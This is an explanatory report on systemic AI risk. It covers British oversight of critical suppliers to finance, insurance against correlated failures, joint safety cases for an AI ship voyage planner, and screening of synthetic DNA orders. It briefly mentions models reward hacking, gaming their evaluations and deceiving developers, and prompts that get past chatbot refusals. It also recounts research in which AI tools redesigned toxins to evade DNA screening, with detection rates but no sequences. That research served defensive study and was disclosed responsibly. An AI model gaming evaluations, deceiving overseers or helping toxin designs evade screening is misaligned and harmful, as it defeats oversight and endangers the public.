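A financial regulator normally has power over the firms it licenses, but not over their suppliers. It can require a bank to negotiate a right to audit its supplier, but a small bank has little leverage over a very large technology company. Even a bank that negotiated well would protect only itself. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the financial sector already recognises that ordinary outsourcing rules deal poorly with supplier concentration.

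Britain addresses this risk through its critical third parties regime, which Parliament created in 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the supplier directly. They can demand information, assess how well its services would withstand disruption, and make and enforce rules for it, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The supplier must manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). Banks remain responsible for choosing suppliers carefully and planning for a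 supplier's failure.

The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and National Law Review reported in July that European authorities had designated 19 suppliers.

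None of the nine British designations went to a company whose main business is developing AI models. Google develops Gemini, and the big cloud companies sell access to several developers' models. But oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so designating a company for its cloud hosting doesn't necessarily bring the AI models it offers under oversight.

In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the AI and cloud suppliers that are critical to finance. After the first designations, it said the government might also need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The committee had also described the Bank's approach to AI as "wait and see", a description the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability rejected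 in a letter (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

Designating a model developer would probably help most with outages and changes to models. Regulators could require the developer to warn banks before changing or withdrawing a model, report incidents quickly, and rehearse a recovery with its largest customers. They could also ask the developer which banks use which models, and so discover a dependency that no bank could see. Asking one supplier might be easier than collecting the same information from hundreds of banks.

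The regime is less suited to shared errors, because it concerns the resilience of services. If a model is fast, secure and always available but underestimates the same credit risk at ten banks, its developer could argue that nothing has disrupted the service. Bank supervisors would then have to find the error through their ordinary checks on how each bank uses models.

Regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The government expects the number of designated companies to stay small, so a developer that supplies only a few important banks may remain outside the regime.

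### Why insurers dislike shared failures

Insurers have a direct financial interest in whether losses occur together. Suppose an insurer covers ten banks, each with a 1% chance a year of losing £100 million through an AI failure. The insurer will pay an average of £10 million a year, whether the failures are independent or shared. If they are independent, £200 million in reserve will cover the claims in about 99.99% of years. If the banks share one model, the insurer will owe £1 billion in one year out of 100. It has to hold much more in reserve for that year, so it will charge higher premiums.

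In practice, insurers don't know the 1% either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examines which AI risks insurance policies cover, exclude or fail to mention. It cites Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer but can't easily price many losses caused by a failure at one AI supplier. Unlike a storm, a rise in a model's errors after an update may have no visible cause or scale of severity, and it can affect every customer using the model at the same time.

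Insurers can respond by excluding AI losses or by limiting their total payout for any one event. An exclusion is some evidence that an insurer fears correlated losses, but the insurer might instead have too little claims history to price even one customer's independent mistakes. A limit on the total payout for failures at one named supplier would be much clearer evidence of concern about correlated losses.

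If an insurance policy excludes a loss, the bank bears it unless it can recover the money from its supplier. Cen and colleagues warn that dominant suppliers can use non-negotiable terms to push liability onto their customers. The AI Security Institute suggests that insurance could encourage resilience if insurers could describe and price AI risks better. For example, an insurer could give a discount to a bank that proved it could operate for a week without its main model. But to price the shared part of the risk, the insurer would need to know which models its other customers used.

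### Could a few strong suppliers be safer?

A large supplier can afford better security staff, more testing and more back-up equipment than a small one. If ten banks each ran their own model, those models might all be badly protected. A fault in a shared model may also be easier to find, because more customers will encounter it, and one repair can fix it for everyone.

Suppose ten banks each use a different model that fails on 1% of days, while a single well-run supplier would fail on only 0.1%. Over 1,000 days, the banks would have about 100 separate failures with their own models, or one day on which all ten failed with the shared supplier. The shared supplier is therefore the better choice unless that one day does more harm than 100 separate failures. It almost certainly wouldn't if the banks use the model to answer customers' questions about opening hours, but it might if they use it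 to approve payments, because businesses across the country could be unable to pay wages or suppliers.

Research on monoculture partly supports the case for concentration. In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues found that firms hired the best people when they all used the newest models from different companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Among firms using AI, those that all relied on one randomly chosen model did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that such a hiring market can lose and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare".

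In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further and argue that critics have overstated the problem, even though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 proof. They reject the common objection that monoculture excludes more people. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when all the results come from one algorithm.

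Hedden and Raghavan's argument about exclusion is weaker for loans than for jobs. A firm with one vacancy has to hire somebody, but a bank can reject everyone who scores below its threshold. They accept that with fixed thresholds, a candidate has a better chance when firms use different algorithms, but reply that this amounts to assuming more jobs. The number of loans can vary, so a shared error could leave a reliable borrower with no loan. Using more varied algorithms would also give loans to some people who can't repay them, so it isn't automatically an improvement.

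They give more weight to the objection that different algorithms contain different information, which a monoculture wastes. They respond that combining several algorithms into one can do at least as well as using them separately, but they consider it unclear whether this is practical. A combined algorithm would also bring back the risk of an outage if every bank got it from the same company.

These arguments are mostly about the quality of decisions when the models are working, so they are less reassuring about an outage or an attack. A well-protected supplier is harder to break into, but it is also a more valuable target because one successful attack could reach every customer. The open connection at Irregular affected several AI developers for much the same reason.

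Banks can keep the advantages of a strong supplier if they can also operate without it for a while. The FCA now expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, maintain fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). But only a minority of firms in the 2026 survey had tested their plans for leaving a supplier. Even a tested plan may fail if several banks intend to switch to the same second supplier, which may not have enough capacity for them all at once.

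A regulator is in the best position to detect such problems, because it can compare banks. It could collect their fallback plans and check whether too many rely on the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends auditing how similarly groups of models behave, in addition to testing each one. A regulator could do this by sending every bank the same invented loan applications and suspicious payments, then counting the cases that most banks got wrong. This could reveal shared errors even among banks with different suppliers.

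## A joint safety argument for a model and its application

Most of the financial firms in the Bank of England's survey relied on their suppliers' assurances about AI, and hospitals and toymakers often have little else to rely on. McDermid and colleagues propose a more demanding approach, in which the developer of a model and the developer of a product built on it both contribute to one written argument that the product is safe for a particular use. They mention that such an argument could cover, for example, a language model that a company fine-tunes to plan voyages for autonomous ships.

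Researchers are already working on such systems. In *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model*, Ud Din, Akram and colleagues (2025) use models such as GPT-4 to turn plain-language commands into plans for unmanned vessels, and refine the plans with feedback from the vessel's controllers. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) concerns models that process both images and text, which a vessel could use to detect hazards and choose safety manoeuvres.

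A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. It sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Engineers are supposed to start it early in development and keep revising it until the system is retired.

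### Turning a general weakness into a hazard

AI researchers know several general ways models go wrong, which McDermid and colleagues call "deviation classes". One is *distributional shift*, in which a model performs worse because conditions differ from those in its training data. Another is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well that its developer didn't intend. These classes are too general for an engineer to act on. She needs to know the *failure modes*, the specific ways a component can fail, and which hazards each could cause.

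McDermid and colleagues illustrate this step with a self-driving car that crosses from France into Germany. To find out whether the shift could make the car unsafe, an engineer would ask whether the two countries have different road signs and whether the same sign means the same thing in both. She would also compare the signs' sizes, which affect how far away the car can detect them. They don't do this for ships, but the process would be similar.

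Suppose a company trains its voyage planner mostly on northern European routes, where port notices give depths in metres. A shipping line then uses it for a voyage to the United States, where a notice gives the depth of a channel as 35 feet, about 11 metres. The planner reads the figure as 35 metres and sends in a ship that needs 13 metres of water.

Engineers look for such possibilities with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which uses a list of prompts called guidewords. The guidewords originally described flows, such as liquid in a pipe, but engineers have adapted them to software and to the vision systems of self-driving cars. Applying them to the voyage planner might produce the following.

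| Guideword | What the planner might do | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leave out a warning about a new wreck | The route crosses the wreck |
| Commission | Add a turn that nobody requested | The ship enters a lane for oncoming traffic |
| Too much | Set too high a speed for a shallow channel | The ship sits lower in the water and may touch the bottom |
| Other than | Read feet as metres | The ship enters water that is too shallow for it |

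The engineer can use the model developer's test results to decide what to test in the planner. Whisper, for example, tends to invent text when the audio contains little usable information. If tests found a similar tendency in the model behind the planner, the engineer would try the planner on ports that publish very few notices. Reward hacking could also lead a planner trained to save fuel to pass closer to a sandbank than any captain would, so she would check how much margin it leaves.

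McDermid and colleagues call this part of their proposal speculative. Engineers can usually say what intended behaviour a conventional system is deviating from, because its purpose is narrow. The voyage planner also has a narrow purpose, so the guidewords fit it fairly well. They would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot, because nobody can specify everything its answers should include.

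### The arithmetic of overlapping safeguards

Once the engineer has a list of hazards, she can draw a *fault tree* for each. She puts the hazard at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the ship to enter the shallow channel, the planner must produce a dangerous route and every safeguard must fail to catch it. She aims for a design in which no single failure is enough to cause a hazard.

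Suppose the shipping line has two safeguards that each miss 1 dangerous plan in 100. If they fail independently, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But if the second safeguard misses half of the plans that the first misses, together they miss 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many.

If a fleet makes 5,000 voyages a year and 1 in 100 has a dangerous plan, the safeguards would need to catch 50 dangerous plans a year. Independent safeguards would let one through about every 200 years, and the overlapping pair about every four years.

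Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't show how much their failures overlap, so the engineer has to run both on the same plans. In a test with 1,000 dangerous plans, the first safeguard should miss about ten. The second would miss about five of those ten if the failures overlap as described, and probably none if they are independent. Confirming the figure of 1 in 10,000 takes a much larger test. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, the engineer would need to test about 30,000 dangerous plans and have none get past both safeguards.

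A second language model that checks the routes may well make the same mistake about feet as the planner, just as the council chatbot's checker might accept the outdated 28-day rule. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. The overrating was especially large for models from the grader's own company.

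A checker from another company may not solve this. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. That pair was extreme, and the figure doesn't measure how often a checker would miss a planner's mistake, so the shipping line would have to measure that itself.

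A cruder safeguard could work better if it fails for different reasons. Suppose ordinary software compares each route with the charted depths and misses 1 dangerous plan in 20, independently of the first safeguard. Together they would miss 1 in 2,000, a tenth as many as the overlapping pair, even though the software alone misses five times as many as the second model. *Navigation-GPT* (2025), which proposes a way to use language models in ship navigation, also cites research suggesting that a model can't be relied on to correct itself across a broad range of tasks.

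The same concern applies to safety cases for the most advanced models. *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, lists arguments that developers could use. One is "deference", in which the developer relies on an AI adviser's judgement that a model is safe. McDermid and colleagues consider this argument especially prone to common mode failures, particularly if the model has learned to game its evaluation. Clymer and colleagues themselves gave none of their arguments full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models.

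### What each party would contribute

McDermid and colleagues divide the joint safety case into four linked arguments, which cover the general model, the version adapted to a purpose, the system that contains it, and the ethics of using it. For the ship, the division might look like this.

| Argument | Main author | What the author must show | Evidence to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Model developer | Its weaknesses are known and its safeguards work as described | Test and red-team results, with the exact version tested |
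| Voyage planner | Company that fine-tuned the model | It plans safe routes for named types of ship and named regions | Error rates by region, and conditions in which nobody should use it |
| Whole ship | Shipbuilder and shipping line | The ship stays safe when the planner makes a mistake | Joint tests of the safeguards, and records of the plans they blocked |
| Ethics | Shipping line, with the people affected | The benefits justify the remaining risk | A record of the trade-offs and of who accepted them |

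Many products let a model look up documents while it works. If the planner looked up port notices this way, the company that fine-tuned it would have to justify that in the second argument. The fourth argument treats safety as one principle among several, including fairness, privacy and transparency. For example, a route that saves fuel by passing close to the coast puts people there at risk from an oil spill, though they gain nothing from the saving. McDermid and colleagues want the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to agree to such trade-offs.

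Certifying the model can't replace the other three arguments, for the same reason that the electric motor was hard to assess apart from a car. The hazard a motor fault creates depends on the car. When a motor cuts out, the car slows down if the motor drives a whole axle, but may pull to one side if it drives only one wheel. Similarly, the model developer can measure how often the model confuses feet with metres, but the shipping line has to work out what that mistake would do to a ship.

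Evidence should also go back to the suppliers. Google DeepMind's safety framework mentions safety cases for keeping the number of incidents below a set level, which sounds alarming when one incident could be a catastrophe. McDermid and colleagues suggest that an "incident" could mean an occasion when a safeguard had to act. On that definition, the shipping line would have about 50 incidents a year to report to the planner's developer, and could learn that something was wrong before a ship ran aground.

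Some dangers don't fit into a safety case for one ship. Aircraft engineers have a separate category, "particular risks", for failures with far-reaching effects, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts the power, fuel and hydraulic lines. McDermid and colleagues would put the theft of a model's weights in this category.

### Who could check the argument

Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency and the US Coast Guard would be responsible for assuring the voyage planner's safety. McDermid and colleagues write that such agencies have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks beyond their domains. A maritime inspector could ask how the ship copes with a bad route, but she might have no right to question a model developer that has never dealt with the shipping line, and no colleague who could interpret the developer's answers.

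McDermid and colleagues propose that national AI regulators advise maritime regulators and handle risks that cross several industries, such as a fault that disables the booking systems for every form of transport at once. Advice would help with maritime regulators' lack of expertise but wouldn't give them power over model developers. Britain's financial regulators needed new legislation to oversee banks' suppliers directly, and maritime regulators would probably need similar legislation.

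Future shipping rules may suit safety cases. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a draft international safety code for autonomous ships that its drafters call a "goal-based instrument". Goal-based rules set out what a ship must achieve and let the builder show how it does so. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety cases belong to this kind of regulation, which favours flexibility over fixed technical requirements.

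The model developer may not want to hand over its evidence. A detailed list of a model's weaknesses would help competitors and attackers, and most makers of AI agents publish no internal safety results. The EU AI Act requires model developers to give some documentation to companies that build on their models, but a fault tree may need more detail than that. An independent assessor could read the confidential results and tell the shipping line only whether they support a particular claim, such as one about how rarely the model confuses units. The shipping line would then have to trust the assessor, and couldn't use the results to look for hazards nobody had asked about.

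*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes tools that could support such an arrangement. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use one tool to check that a safety case is complete and its evidence authentic. A registry would store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

Updates to the model are a harder problem. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume the approved system won't change, which its owner can't guarantee if another company can change the model. Suppose a new version reads feet correctly but leaves out more warnings about wrecks. The old test results no longer show that the planner is safe, and the two safeguards may overlap more than before. The shipping line could insist on keeping a fixed version, but it would miss later repairs,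 and the developer might eventually withdraw it.

Alternatively, the companies could repeat the tests after each update. Lee and colleagues' tools would automatically add new results to the safety case and track which risks and controls each one concerns. That would work well for a known failure, such as misreading feet. But an update can introduce a failure mode that isn't in the fault tree, and finding it would require another hazard analysis.

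Engineers still do most of this analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues consider unworkable for foundation models because they have so many applications and change so quickly. They suggest using tools that inject simulated errors into a model to see what happens, and perhaps using foundation models to search for deviation classes. The second idea brings back the problem of overlap, because a model may be bad at finding weaknesses it shares with the model it is examining.

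### Safety cases in practice

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, but Feakins and colleagues argue that work on safety cases for the most advanced models has departed from what made the method useful elsewhere. They think researchers have concentrated on justifying the release of a model that has already been developed, mainly by showing that tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to cover earlier decisions too, such as what to leave out of the training data, and to continue through monitoring after release.

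Developers don't design a model's abilities the way engineers design a wing. Lee and colleagues emphasise that developers discover many of these abilities only after training, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests. Decisions about training data can make a weakness less likely but can't show that it is absent. A joint safety case could partly make up for this, because the ship around the model is ordinary engineering. The shipping line can restrict the planner to tested regions, add the depth check, and keep an officer on shore who can stop the ship.

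A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that people write to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases would harm researchers' reasoning and that researchers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the criticism in principle, but a company that wants to release a product still has a strong incentive to look for evidence that the product is safe.

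One remedy would be for a red team to write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, and for a regulator to read both. Clymer and colleagues proposed this, and McDermid and colleagues are attracted to the idea. For the voyage planner, the red team might look for a port notice that causes the planner and its checker to make the same mistake. Feakins and colleagues are less impressed, pointing out that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the method's inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. Ibrahim Habli is an author of both the McDermid and Feakins papers, so the specialists at York haven't settled the question.

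Nobody appears to have published a joint safety case for a real product, with evidence from both the model developer and the application developer. McDermid and colleagues only sketch the structure. Feakins and colleagues work through an example with two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, but they built it from existing research as an illustration, and it doesn't concern a particular application. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York has announced a "world-first comprehensive safety argument" for AI. McDermid, the centre's director, says it can be applied to shipping, cars and healthcare, but a completed case for a ship would be much stronger evidence that engineers could use the method there.

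Lee and colleagues come closer to practice with a case study of an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. They describe earlier AI safety cases as isolated examples, each dealing with one problem such as misuse or updates. Their case study demonstrates a method for building safety cases, but it doesn't show that competing companies would exchange the evidence a joint case needs.

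A first joint case would be easier to make for a product much more limited than an autonomous ship. A shipping line could use a fixed version of a planner on a few familiar routes, with an officer approving every plan. The model developer would then need to supply evidence only about the weaknesses that appear in the fault tree. It might be more willing to share that evidence than a full account of how it built the model.

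## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order before filling it, and the check is the same whether the customer used a well-protected chatbot, a modified open model or no AI at all. This protection needs nothing from the model developer, whereas a joint safety case needs evidence that the developer may not want to share.

Screening is meant to stop people from obtaining the material for a biological weapon. An AI model can supply advice or a design, but anyone who wants to act on it still needs biological material, which may include synthetic DNA.

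### How suppliers check orders

Biologists routinely buy custom DNA online, for example to study a protein that might help treat a disease. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how a scientist sends a sequence to a supplier, which ships a vial within days. Before making the DNA, a careful supplier uses software to compare the order with known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that such a supplier also checks whether the customer's institution is legitimate and the stated purpose plausible, since the risk depends on who is ordering as well as on what they order.

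When an order produces a match, the supplier investigates before deciding whether to fill it. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

Suspicious orders seem rare. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. James Diggans, the company's head of biosecurity, thinks the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. But referrals could also be low because the checks deterred people from ordering, or because people went to a less careful supplier.

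Some suppliers don't screen at all. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system". He explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, so a company that skips it may win the business. Gammack has a commercial interest in making his competitors bear the same costs, but his description of the incentive could still be accurate.

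### What model safeguards and screening each miss

Model developers guard against biological misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, adding filters that block such requests or the answers to them, and setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. These measures act earlier than DNA screening and can also stop harmful advice that would never lead to a DNA order.

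A developer's safeguards on a model work only while the developer controls it, so they offer little protection once the weights are published. A capability threshold in one developer's safety framework also does not restrict a competitor that has no such framework.

Specialised biological design tools, which are AI models that propose new proteins, are a further gap because a chatbot's refusals don't affect someone who uses these tools directly. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* notes that many of them are open source.

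Safeguards in the model can also obstruct useful work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. A DNA supplier can more easily tell good uses from bad ones because it can ask who the customer is and call the customer's employer.

Screening can't stop an order that goes to a supplier with no checks, and it may not recognise a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything in the database. It also does nothing about methods that don't require synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, raises that last concern in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal *Science*.

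Model safeguards and DNA screening work well together because they mostly fail for different reasons. A prompt that gets past a chatbot's refusals doesn't change the database a supplier uses to screen orders. The exception is an AI design tool that can also disguise a dangerous sequence, which Microsoft's researchers tested for.

### Redesigned toxins

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, used open-source design tools to generate thousands of altered versions of a known toxin. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but is meant to keep the meaning. In computer simulations, most of these versions looked likely to get past the screening systems DNA suppliers were using.

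The researchers took an early paper to a workshop that October. According to The Tech (2025), Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably shouldn't distribute it. They decided to follow the practice security researchers use for new software flaws, telling the people who could fix the problem before telling the public. For ten months they worked confidentially with DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software. They sent a software update to suppliers around the world and published their study in *Science* in October 2025.

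Eric Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* summarises a published study in which Wittmann and colleagues worked with four companies to test and improve screening methods. One tool had flagged only about 23% of the AI-redesigned toxins, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After most of the companies upgraded their software, average detection rose to 72%.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report a much higher figure in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The updated tools detected an average of 97% of the designs that computer measures rated as more likely to still work like the natural protein. The two results are compatible because a redesign that no longer works is harmless, so the tools don't need to catch it.

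AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the other 3% still gets through. This figure is an average across the tools, not the probability that an attack would succeed. An attacker would also have to pick a design that worked, get past the customer check and do the laboratory work.

The researchers only ran simulations, so they couldn't establish whether the redesigned toxins would have been toxic. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in a laboratory with harmless proteins. The results suggest that the design tools may not yet be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it so much that updated screening software misses it.

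A customer might also try to order a redesigned sequence in pieces. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested the four updated tools on short pieces. Two performed well without further changes. The third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but other versions from the companies that make those two tools did better. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use screening software, so independent tests would be valuable.

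If a future design tool could make a working toxin that barely resembled any known one, the toxin could evade every screening tool that works by resemblance at once. This would be a common-cause failure, so buying a second screening tool of the same kind wouldn't help much. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues say current design tools appear largely incapable of making such a toxin, but they expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve.

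The proposed remedy is software that predicts what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins must meet physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. It suggests starting with toxins, which are the easiest case. As of July 2026, no such system was ready for everyday use.

### How much AI helps a novice

The value of screening depends partly on how many people could carry out an attack if they had the material. AI might increase that number by teaching beginners the laboratory skills that experts learn over years. AI models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But Bean and colleagues found that models could do well on medical exam questions and still fail to help the public, and models could similarly fail to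 help beginners in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous requests switched off.

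Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned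 comparison. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

The chat records help explain why AI made so little difference. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when analysing sequences or recommending materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with AI found it less useful as the weeks passed.

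The trial has other limits. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The participants were beginners, so the results provide little evidence about how much AI could help a trained biologist or a well-funded team. The study also provided the materials, so participants had no contact with DNA suppliers. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials, and screening is meant to make that step harder.

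Developers assess the biological risks of their own models, but outsiders may not see the full assessment. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. SecureBio calls its review the first of its kind. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cited in the same roundup, finds that would-be attackers still face many hurdles but quotes an expert who expects the risk to be much greater within a year unless somebody intervenes.

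Screening is useful even if AI helps novices very little, because it also applies to experts who need no help. Governments can therefore require screening without first settling how much AI helps novices.

### The law in December 2026

For years the US government only recommended screening. Guidance from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, asks suppliers to verify who receives sequences of concern and to keep records. In 2024 the White House issued a framework for screening orders. From 13 October 2026, it was due to require suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not they resemble a listed threat. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted 11 days before the deadline that the promised guidance had not appeared. The technology for judging a sequence's function wasn't ready either.

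The White House replaced the framework on 5 November, 15 months after the deadline in an executive order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for screening laws, explains the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy comes fully into force in October 2027 and will require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

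The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised. Gronvall points out that this rule doesn't cover the many machines already in use, and that manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy them back.

Researchers who break the rules can immediately lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. But the policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them doesn't have to screen orders, and anyone planning an attack could avoid the rules by not using a federal grant.

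Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could divide an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. Central reporting could help if the suppliers flag enough of the pieces. NIST will also test the software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. This should raise standards, but a mistake in the list could affect every certified supplier, just as an error in a shared AI model can affect every bank that uses it. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do all this in time.

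Bills in Congress would go further. S. 3741, introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, also deals with screening. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already aiming for a combined version in the next Congress.

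| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued in November; fully in force in October 2027 | Only if they want to sell to federally funded researchers |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Before Congress | Not unless Congress passes them |
| UK screening guidance | Published in 2024 | No, it is voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 | Not until the Parliament and the Council adopt it |

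New Zealand has also put forward a screening framework, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

American rules may influence foreign suppliers, because those that want to sell to federally funded American laboratories will have to meet them. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. This incentive is weak for suppliers with few American customers. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening in their AI talks.

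The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad et al., *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those passed the tests, 28% of all suppliers would still miss a dangerous order. A customer refused by one supplier could try another, so reporting refused orders to the authorities is very important. Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers' disclosures to be vague enough that an attacker can't tell which companies are likely to fill a dangerous order.

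### Adapting society to AI

DNA screening is an example of *societal adaptation*, Bernardi and colleagues' term for reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They describe a chain of five steps: the capability's development, its spread, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Refusals and limits on releasing models affect the first two steps, while adaptation can reduce harm at the other three by making harmful use more difficult, stopping the use from causing harm, or limiting the damage afterwards.

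Screening makes synthetic DNA harder to misuse. Gronvall regards it as only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic. Those measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they would be useful even if predictions about AI are wrong.

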